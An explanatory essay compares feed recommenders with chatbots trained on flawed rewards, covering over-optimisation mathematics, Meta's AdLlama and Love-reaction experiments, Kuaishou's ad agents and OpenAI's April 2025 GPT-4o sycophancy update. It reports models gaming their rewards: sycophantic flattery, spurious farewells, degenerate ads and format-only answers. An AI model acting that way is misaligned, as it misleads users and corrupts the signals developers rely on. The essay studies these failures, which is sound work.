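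One clear advantage of generators over traditional feeds is that users tell them what they want. A chatbot, for example, receives a request in words at the start of every exchange. Someone who picks one of ten videos can't use the click to ask for an eleventh. But Nina can write, "Fewer race quarrels, more about knee recovery, until I'm running again." She is asking for something she has never clicked on and less of something else, and she is saying when the request should end.

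Feeds now accept such requests too. Instagram began testing a tool called Your Algorithm on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025. It extended the tool to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. The tool shows users an editable list of topics inferred from their activity. On Threads, another Meta app, people could at first make requests only in public posts that began "Dear Algo". Since June they can also make them privately, and they choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, as Сизов (2026) explains in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* ("The next step in the evolution of social networks").

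Facebook followed in October. Its users can type what they want to see, and after they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what they liked or disliked about it. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that recommendations respond immediately. Independent developers have gone further. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets people see how it works and change it.

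It is unclear how much these requests change what a feed is rewarded for. Meta's language models interpret the request, and the ranking system combines it with the data the platform already has about the user, according to InternetUA's *Facebook дозволить власними словами налаштувати стрічку й Reels* ("Facebook will let people adjust the feed and Reels in their own words") (2026). If Nina asks for more about running, a system that still ranks by engagement within that topic could show her the angriest running videos.

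Few people may ask a system for what they want at all. When Facebook introduced its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, Meta (2022) noted that they supplied far fewer examples than the billions of likes and other interactions. A commentary in Social Media Today predicted that few users would bother with Instagram's manual controls, since most just want to start scrolling. An engineer on Netflix's recommender likewise said from experience that people don't want to spend time improving an app that takes up a tiny part of their day.

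Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models mathematically when a request is worth the trouble. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long she stays. One kind of item, a, is tempting and holds everyone longer than the other kind, b, which is worth more to users like Nina. The algorithm maximises engagement and uses each response to update its estimate of the kind of user it is serving.

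Nina can steer the algorithm by refusing the tempting items, but she gives up some enjoyment each time. If enough other users really do prefer those items, so that people like Nina can't shift the default by their numbers, refusing pays off only when

horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the values of the two items to her, and her horizon is roughly how many recommendations ahead she considers. If a recovery video is worth 10 to her and a quarrel 8, her horizon must be longer than five recommendations. If the quarrel is worth only 2, the threshold falls to 1.25. When her horizon is too short, she watches the quarrels and the algorithm keeps showing them.

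Shirali then adds a button that costs the user a little effort and brings no direct reward. The condition becomes

horizon > [r(b) − (k × r(a) − c)] / (r(b) − r(a))

where c is the cost of pressing the button and k is the time that b holds her divided by the time that a does. Suppose a quarrel holds Nina for twenty minutes and a recovery video for ten, so that k is 0.5, and the button costs her 1. The threshold drops from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because she can now reveal what she is after without refusing every quarrel. If it cost her 4, the advantage would disappear.

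The same reasoning covers an engineer who wants a short answer from a chatbot that charges for each call. Typing a request takes more effort than pressing a button but conveys more, and a request that expires after a week takes more effort still because the user has to repeat it. The model also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how users behave. Stated wishes therefore help most when people know what they want, look some way ahead, and can ask with little effort. They can bring a system closer to what Nina would endorse on reflection, but they can't correct a mistaken belief about her knee.

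### Targets that laboratories publish

Chatbot developers have begun to set targets in words by publishing descriptions of how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness the foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also gives weight to requests, but under it the model should consider the user's long-term flourishing as well.

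Anthropic's constitution rejects engagement as a goal in itself. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec told the model not to pursue revenue for the company as an end in itself, which removes one motive for prolonging a conversation.

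On reliance, Anthropic uses the third target almost word for word. Under its constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills needs a different kind of help. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section discouraging language likely to increase isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and its newer edition includes human agency among the five values.

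OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to be honest, and Anthropic's constitution rules out even white lies. If Nina writes, "Just tell me I'll be fine," a model that followed either company's document would not say so if it had reason to think it was false, even though she asked for that answer and would probably rate it highly. The documents are more likely to differ when she asks for a race plan and no lecture. OpenAI's starts from her instruction, while Anthropic's gives more explicit weight to her long-term interests, but both leave room for a plan with a brief warning.

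To use either document as a reward, a developer must turn its sentences into training examples, comparisons or scores, and each of those is a proxy that can go wrong.

### Satisfaction now and well-being later

Most of those training signals concern a single reply or conversation. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out much of what matters. The paper uses "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. A rater can judge which of two replies is more useful today, but not whether a year of such replies will leave the user less able to do the work alone.

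Denton and colleagues review evidence on how AI affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions, and sense of identity and control. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, for example, AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded the expertise that specialists need to check its work. But practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make people more confident in the real one, and carefully designed tutoring can help students learn. Denton and colleagues make a good case that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete target. They don't show how much of the harm comes from how developers train models, and they say that training is only one cause among several.

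Experience with recommender systems suggests that return visits can be a misleading basis for reward. After platforms found that clicks often diverged from users' longer-term interests, many turned to "long-term value", which they usually measured by whether people kept coming back. Denton and colleagues object that people also come back to things they are addicted to. Return visits can also understate a system's value, since a student may stop seeing a good tutor after learning what they needed.

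One proposal is for developers to reward systems using signals that cover whole conversations and longer periods. Such signals are hard to obtain. Diary studies and repeated surveys reach relatively few people, and the chatbot's effect is hard to isolate from everything else in a user's life. The results also tend to arrive after developers have finished training the model.

One objection to rewarding a system for users' long-term good is that it is paternalistic. Nina is an adult, and she may reasonably value this race more than her knee. People and cultures also disagree about what a good life is, so a company that rewards its model for promoting well-being has to decide what well-being means for millions of users. Denton and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and ask developers to state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period, and by which values. They don't want to replace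 immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare.

The objection is much weaker against honesty. Telling Nina that she risks a lasting injury gives her a reason to change her mind and leaves the decision with her. Refusing to discuss the race, or exaggerating the danger to keep her at home, would take part of that decision away from her. A developer can therefore hold a chatbot to a strict standard of truth without first deciding what is good for its users.

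The Netflix engineer raised a more practical difficulty, which is how to measure alignment. The engineer argued that people would surely rather have Netflix's recommendations than a random selection, so in a basic sense the system is already aligned. Without a way to measure anything beyond that, nobody can tell whether a change is progress. One user replied that even that basic claim was too generous. The user had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than intended, and proposed a minimal test of whether people are better off because the recommender exists.

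A company could try to answer that by switching recommendations off for some volunteers, chosen at random, and asking all the volunteers months later how they felt about their viewing. For a chatbot, it could also check a sample of replies for false statements, which measures one part of the target without a months-long wait. Either test could show that a change had made things worse, though neither would produce a single number for alignment.

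The engineer also asked what Netflix should conclude if it ranked by stated preferences and more people cancelled. Netflix sells subscriptions, so it has a reason to offer what people will pay for, and payment is perhaps the best evidence of what they want. But a cancellation is also behavior that someone has to interpret. Nina might cancel a coaching app because its advice bored her or because her knee had healed, and the payment record would look the same.

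## Why a flawed reward does more damage in a generator

Any score that a system uses to choose its output is partly wrong:

score = true value + error

An output can score highest because it is good or because its score overstates its quality. The highest-scoring output therefore tends to be overrated, even if the scoring errors average zero across all outputs.

Suppose that true values and errors follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of ten outputs will score 2.18 on average, of which 1.09 is true value and 1.09 is error. The best of a thousand will score 4.58, and again half of that is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for bell curves. The share of a high score that is real equals

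Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

Recommenders have this problem too. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes it in online advertising, where the ads a ranker selects tend to have predicted click rates above their true ones. The predictions affect bids and what advertisers pay, so the overestimates cost money. The paper presents a way to reduce them without making the ranking worse.

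With errors of this kind, searching through more outputs still helps, because the true value of the highest-scoring output keeps rising, though only half as fast as its score. More searching does real harm only when a few outputs have very large errors. Suppose a chatbot drafts several replies to Nina's question about her knee and sends the one with the highest score. One draft in a thousand contains a trick, such as a confident promise of recovery, that makes the reward model score it above all the others. The true value of these drafts is 0, the average for all replies, and the reward model scores every other draft correctly.

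| Drafts | Chance that a trick wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.0 |

A flaw in a reward model does more damage when the system searches harder for high scores, so a model that is useful with a hundred drafts can be useless with ten thousand.

### How far ranking and training can move the output

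The KL divergence offers a way to measure that search. In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, as Nina's chatbot did. Take any possible output, and let u be the share of the model's draws that score lower. For this output to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the output's original probability by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

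KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 12.8 nats for n = 1,000,000. Once n is large, multiplying the number of draws by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the divergence approaches but never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats for a thousand draws. The formula overestimates the divergence because it assumes that every draw is different, when in fact outputs can repeat and further draws don't change the result once the best output has appeared.

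With L equally likely outputs, the divergence levels off near ln L once n is about as large as L. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is very unlikely to appear twice, as with long texts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the proof of the bound to cases where different outputs can have the same score.

A recommender's pool sets a ceiling of this kind. A ranker that always picks the top-scoring video out of a hundred million is 18.4 nats from picking at random, which is as far as it can get. If it ranked only 300 random candidates, it would be at most 4.7 nats away. A real feed's candidates are far from random, so it can exceed 4.7 nats, but it can't exceed 18.4.

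Reinforcement learning can move a generator much further than best-of-n can, because each round of training samples replies from the model as updated by the previous round. Replies that were practically impossible at the start can become common. Suppose the original model gives each token of a hundred-token reply a probability of one in ten. The whole reply then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of 230 nats from the original model. Best-of-n would need around 10¹⁰⁰ draws to find the same reply.

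A KL penalty can give a generator the limit it otherwise lacks. If scores span ten points and the penalty β is 0.5 points per nat, the best policy must lie within 20 nats of the original model, because moving further would incur a penalty of more than ten points, which no gain in score could offset. The developer chooses this limit and can loosen it, whereas the size of the pool limits a recommender whatever its developer does.

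Even a tight limit on how far a policy moves from the original model may fail if the reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the original model writes a meaningless reply once in a trillion times, and the reward model mistakenly gives that reply a million points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand times gains a thousand points of average reward but moves only 0.02 nats from the original model. The penalty is therefore tiny, even though users gain nothing. When the errors have light tails, as in a bell curve, a suitable penalty prevents this failure. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails, but warned that other sources of reward might differ.

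### Outputs unlike those in the training data

Gao and colleagues use length to show how a reward model can fail on outputs unlike any that people have judged. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Reinforcement learning then produces answers longer than any in the data, and at some point the extra length stops helping. In other experiments, the researchers had seen models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

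A recommender has a milder version of this problem with new items. A new video can be unusual, but a person made it for other people to watch, and it probably resembles many older videos. The platform can also show it to a few thousand users and use their reactions to correct a bad prediction. A reply written only for Nina has no other readers whose reactions could correct its score. The developer can collect new judgements of similar replies and refit the reward model, but that happens after Nina has read her reply.

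Gao and colleagues recommend this kind of refitting, using fresh judgements of the model's current output. They calculate that, for the same total movement, more rounds of refitting should raise the true score, though the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Refitting also does not reduce ordinary noise in the judgements, which causes the bell-curve errors described earlier.

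### What experiments on over-optimisation have found

Over-optimisation means raising a system's score past the point where its true quality improves. It is hard to measure with human judges because the experiments need so many judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and called its scores the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores, and checked the results against the gold reward.

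The gold reward rose and then fell while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with ln d in place of the second d.

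Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, and it did not produce better output at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

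They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Many changes to a model's wording increase the divergence without affecting either reward. The figures show how far each method can shift the model's outputs, but the harm depends on which changes it makes. Training that uses 230 nats is therefore not necessarily 18 times as dangerous as choosing the best of a million draws, which uses 12.8.

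The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later research has also found over-optimisation in RLHF, best-of-n sampling, and methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Larger models don't reliably avoid it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews research in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion, but in other tests it reviews, more capable agents often got higher scores and worse true results.

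A poorly chosen reward can make the gap very large. In one experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer questions about charts but rewarded only the format of its answers. Its reward rose by a factor of 4.7, while its accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.1.

A more precise account of how much optimisation a given amount of data can support comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They show that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

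√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

The proof treats the possible replies as draws from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and the developer has no evidence about the quality of any others. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, so the gain can grow no faster than √(ln M). Each additional nat of movement without extra over-optimisation requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

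Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and as many as 8,192 draws per prompt. When the labels contained no noise, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm of M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They have not tested the formula with human judgements or with reinforcement learning that changes the model itself.

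If the formula holds more widely, collecting more comparisons would do little to fix a generator's reward. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6, so the data would support roughly 12.6 nats of movement in the right direction, while training can move a model by hundreds. A large recommender is better placed because it can record reactions to most of the items it might show.

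According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), developers mostly respond to a flawed reward by either making the reward model harder to exploit or limiting how far training can move the policy. Meta mainly used such limits when it trained a model to write advertisements.

### AdLlama: training on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's text. When it launched in November 2023, it used a language model that imitated a curated set of ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to write text that attracts more clicks.

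The training data came from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts with the same image, title and audience. Because only the text differed, Meta could attribute a difference in click rates to the wording. Meta trained the reward model on about 7 million pairs of these texts. Given a new pair, the model identified the text with more clicks about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

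Meta then used reinforcement learning to maximise

reward − β × KL − α × length

where length is the number of tokens and α is the penalty per token. The length penalty was there to counter the model's tendency to write ads that were too long.

The model over-optimised despite both penalties. After a certain number of training steps, its ads became irrelevant or repetitive even though its reward kept rising. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a version of the model from partway through training. They monitored training with a second reward model, fitted to different data, and had people judge a small sample of ads.

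Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% of ad views. The p-value was 0.0296, which means a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations.

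The result shows that a weak reward can still be useful under close supervision. With AdLlama, the advertiser supplied the original text, chose which suggestions to use, and could edit them first. Each chosen ad then joined a pool of up to five variations, which Meta could show to many people. A chatbot that writes to one person has none of these safeguards.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to provide a steady signal. They don't report whether purchases rose, whether the ads were accurate, or whether people were glad they had clicked. An ad that promised too much could raise the click rate and leave customers worse off. There is no evidence that AdLlama wrote such ads, but they would have counted as successes in the test. The test also didn't compare advertisers using AdLlama with advertisers who had no AI tool.

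### Kuaishou: feedback first, with minimum standards

Kuaishou's system, which generates advertising videos in advance for predicted interests, uses a more elaborate reward. Written out for a video y, the formula that Cheng and colleagues give is

R(y) = feedback(y) − λ₁ × max(0, τ₁ − match(y)) − λ₂ × max(0, τ₂ − quality(y))

Feedback covers reactions such as clicks, likes and purchases. Match measures how well the video fits the predicted interest, and quality covers the picture, sound and effects. A video loses points for falling below either threshold, τ₁ or τ₂, but gains nothing for exceeding it. Training adjusts the weights λ₁ and λ₂ according to how far the videos fall short.

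Suppose both weights are 2, both thresholds are 0.7, and two videos match the predicted interest equally well. The first has a feedback score of 1.0 and a quality score of 0.5, for a total of 0.6. The second scores 0.9 for feedback and 0.7 for quality, for a total of 0.9, so it wins. If the first video's feedback score were 1.5, it would win despite its poor quality, because the standards penalize low quality but don't forbid it.

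For the agents that make the videos, Kuaishou set each threshold 1.1 standard deviations above the starting model's average. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 14% of the starting model's videos would meet a given threshold. The recommender that predicts the interests has a much looser threshold for match and none for quality. Kuaishou also kept a KL penalty.

The feedback term is the most likely source of trouble. Real reactions are sparse and arrive late, so Kuaishou adds predictions from the ranking models it already uses. Those models learned from reactions to videos already on the platform, so their predictions may be less accurate for a new kind of generated video. If the same models also help choose which ads to show, an overrated video could get both a higher reward in training and more viewers. Real reactions can correct such errors over time, since many people may see the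 same generated video.

Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the predictions were as accurate for generated videos as for uploaded ones. Every reward they compared included the feedback term, so the comparisons can't show what the predicted part contributed or whether training exploited its errors. The live test measured only revenue, so it can't show this either.

Three AI models and 20 human annotators judged the videos separately. The annotators, who included engineers, product managers and advertising clients, preferred the agents' videos in 52.9% of comparisons and those from a fixed production process in 34.4%. This is reasonable evidence that the agents' videos were better produced, but little evidence about whether ordinary viewers found the ads honest or useful. None of the three terms in the reward measures honesty.

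### Creators adapt to the ranker too

So far, the comparison has treated a recommender's pool as fixed, but creators adapt to what a ranker rewards, as YouTube's uploaders did with their lurid thumbnails. Search engines gave rise to an industry that helps websites rank higher. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) model this as an "exposure game", in which creators design content to reach as many users as possible under a given ranking rule. They prove that seemingly minor technical choices in the ranker can change what creators have reason to make, and suggest that platforms use such models to check a ranker before releasing it.

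If creators keep adapting to the ranking, the ceiling of 18.4 nats applies only to today's pool. Next year's pool may contain videos that nobody would have made under a different ranking. A recommender and the creators who adapt to it can together produce new content optimized for a score, as a generator does.

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers a theoretical platform that shows viewers their favourite type of content regardless of quality. Creators then gain nothing from extra effort, and quality collapses. A minimum standard for exposure gives them a reason to do better, and Kuaishou's thresholds are meant to do the same for its video agents.

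In other models, creators adapt less. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) assumes that creators stay within their area of expertise and change only how often they post, which it describes as common on mature platforms such as YouTube and Instagram. A flawed ranking would then affect the amount of each kind of content more than the content itself. The conclusions of these mathematical models depend heavily on what they allow creators to change, and the models can't show how far any real pool of content has moved.

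Creators adapt more slowly than a model in training. A video-maker has to guess from the view count what the ranker rewarded, whereas a generator in training can produce thousands of drafts and receive an exact score for each one. But this difference is shrinking as creators start to use generators. An advertiser with AdLlama can produce and test several texts in the time it once took to write one.

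Creators also depend on real audiences. AdLlama's irrelevant and repetitive ads scored well with its reward model, but a creator who published such text would probably attract few clicks and soon stop. Creators can therefore gain much more from a weakness in viewers, such as a readiness to click on a shocking thumbnail, than from a prediction error that real reactions have exposed.

Recommenders and generators therefore differ most when the reward model incorrectly predicts how people will react. A generator can find and exploit such errors before anyone sees the output, and a reply tailored to one user may never reach enough people to reveal them. The difference is much smaller when the prediction is right but the target is wrong. If people do click on misleading content, rewarding clicks will lead both creators and generators to produce it, though a generator can start doing so sooner.

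## Users' reactions as a training reward

People constantly show what they think of a feed or a chatbot by tapping a heart or a thumb, rephrasing a question, or closing the app. Recommenders have long learned from these reactions, and chatbot developers now train on them too, but the same tap has different effects in the two systems.

### What a like changes

Suppose Nina likes a video that promises to cure a sore knee in a week. The recommender raises its estimate of how much similar users will like the video and shows it to more of them. The video doesn't change, and if those viewers dislike it, the recommender lowers its estimate and shows the video to fewer people.

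Suppose a chatbot tells Nina that her knee will be fine by Sunday, and she taps a heart. The developer can't promote that reply to other people because it answers only her question. The heart is useful only as evidence of what kind of reply gets hearts. If the reward model learns that reassuring replies get hearts, training will make the chatbot more reassuring with everyone, including people who never tap hearts and people who ask about chest pain.

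A ranker also generalizes. After Nina likes a video with a confident title, the ranker may learn that injured runners respond to such titles and promote other videos that have them. But it can only promote existing videos, and users' reactions to each one can correct the mistake.

Reactions in a feed also come with comparisons. If Nina scrolls past two videos and plays the third, she has shown that she prefers it to the other two. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) notes that systems trained on clicks treat them as relative preferences, not absolute judgements. A chatbot usually shows only one reply, so Nina's heart reaction to it doesn't show whether she would have liked an honest answer better.

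### How reactions shape the next round

In a ranked feed, reactions feed back through exposure and then through the pool:

1. The ranker shows a user a few items and leaves out the rest.
2. The user reacts to some of the items on the screen.
3. The platform updates the ranker, which gives popular items more exposure and therefore more reactions.
4. Creators see what did well and make more of it.
5. The ranker chooses from the changed pool.

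Early luck can last a long time in this loop. Suppose 5% of viewers would like each of two exercise videos. The platform shows each video to a hundred people, and by chance eight like the first and two like the second. A ranker that always picks the video with the higher like rate will then show only the first. That video's rate will drift down towards 5%, but it will still be above the second video's recorded 2%, which can't be corrected because the second video gets no new viewers. Platforms can prevent this by showing some items that have low like rates or few views.

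Any system that filters what people see has the same gap in its data. OPPO's phone assistant, which has more than 150 million monthly users, suggests queries when someone opens it. According to *InitGen* (2026), click data exist only for the suggestions that get through filtering and ranking.

In a chatbot, reactions feed back through the model's parameters, also called its weights:

1. The chatbot writes replies, and a small share of users react.
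2. The developer fits a reward model to those reactions.
3. Training shifts the chatbot towards replies with high predicted scores.
4. The developer releases the new version to everyone.
5. Users react to the new version's replies, which supply the data for the next one.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 rounds of a similar process at Meta, which used it to improve the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training on conversations with the latest version instead of older versions raised engagement per active user by 10.6%. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to train each new version on conversations with the one just before it.

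A habit can pass from one version of a model to the next even if the reward model doesn't score it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations. Experiments with simulated vulnerable users have shown that training on users' reactions can also teach a model to treat some people differently.

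Memory creates another loop without training. The product saves what Nina says about herself and places a summary before her next question. The model adapts its reply to the summary, and her response becomes part of the record. This changes neither the model's weights nor the replies other people get.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what happens when a company rewards a chatbot for users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, called a Love reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

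The researchers chose hearts partly because of their link to retention, which they defined as still using the chatbot 8 to 14 days after the first day. They compared hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down from users' first day, adjusting for how many prompts each person sent and how often they generated images. When the share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower.

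This link is a modest basis for a reward. For someone with a 50% chance of returning, 8% better odds mean a chance of about 52%. A difference of ten percentage points is also 100 times the average rate of one heart per thousand messages. The link may not be causal, since people who already enjoy the chatbot are likely to both tap hearts and come back.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. The model scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

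To test whether the reward model's scores tracked users' reactions, the researchers scored replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had seen in live tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn Love reactions. The result therefore shows only that the reward model could predict reactions before anything was optimized against it, when a proxy is most reliable.

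Meta next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The training reward for each version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' judgements. Only the weight on predicted hearts differed. A KL penalty limited how far each version could move from the original model. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

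| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With these gains, a million replies would receive about 1,100 hearts under the moderate version and 1,280 under the aggressive one, compared with 1,000 under the baseline. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains are 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

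Han and colleagues describe helpfulness as falling by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, but only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, not percentage changes. Under the usual formula for converting score differences into preferences, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. Safety violations rose by roughly an eighth in both versions, but without a margin of error it is hard to tell how much of that is chance.

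The new versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot also started saying goodbye at the wrong time, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user greeted the moderate version partway through a conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

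People often tap a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned this correlation, and the chatbot learned to produce farewells, even though users were not necessarily reacting to the farewell itself. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

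The farewells explain little of the gain. The aggressive version added "bye" to about two more replies in every hundred. Even if each of these was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, which may be a real improvement for someone who wants company. The live test can't show whether it is, because it measured hearts, not whether people came back or found the replies useful.

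Han and colleagues suggest counting heart reactions only when a reply also scores well enough on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores, because in a sum enough charm can make up for a useless answer.

The team behind Meta's AI characters did not use users' reactions as a direct reward. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on these reactions favors long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The team used predictions of users' thumbs-ups and replies only to help choose among drafts for the training data. Its main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two responses.

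Annotators did not remove the risk of over-optimization. One version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons when scored by a reward model for user conversations, but in only 43.7% when scored by a reward model for internal conversations. When Meta released the version, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

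Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful. It became widely known as a problem when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

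The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose the main reward puts an honest reply 0.4 points ahead of a flattering one. Adding the thumbs reward favors the flattering reply by 0.2 points, and two other changes favor it by 0.15 points each. No one or two of these changes would reverse the order, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1 points.

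OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the test results rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

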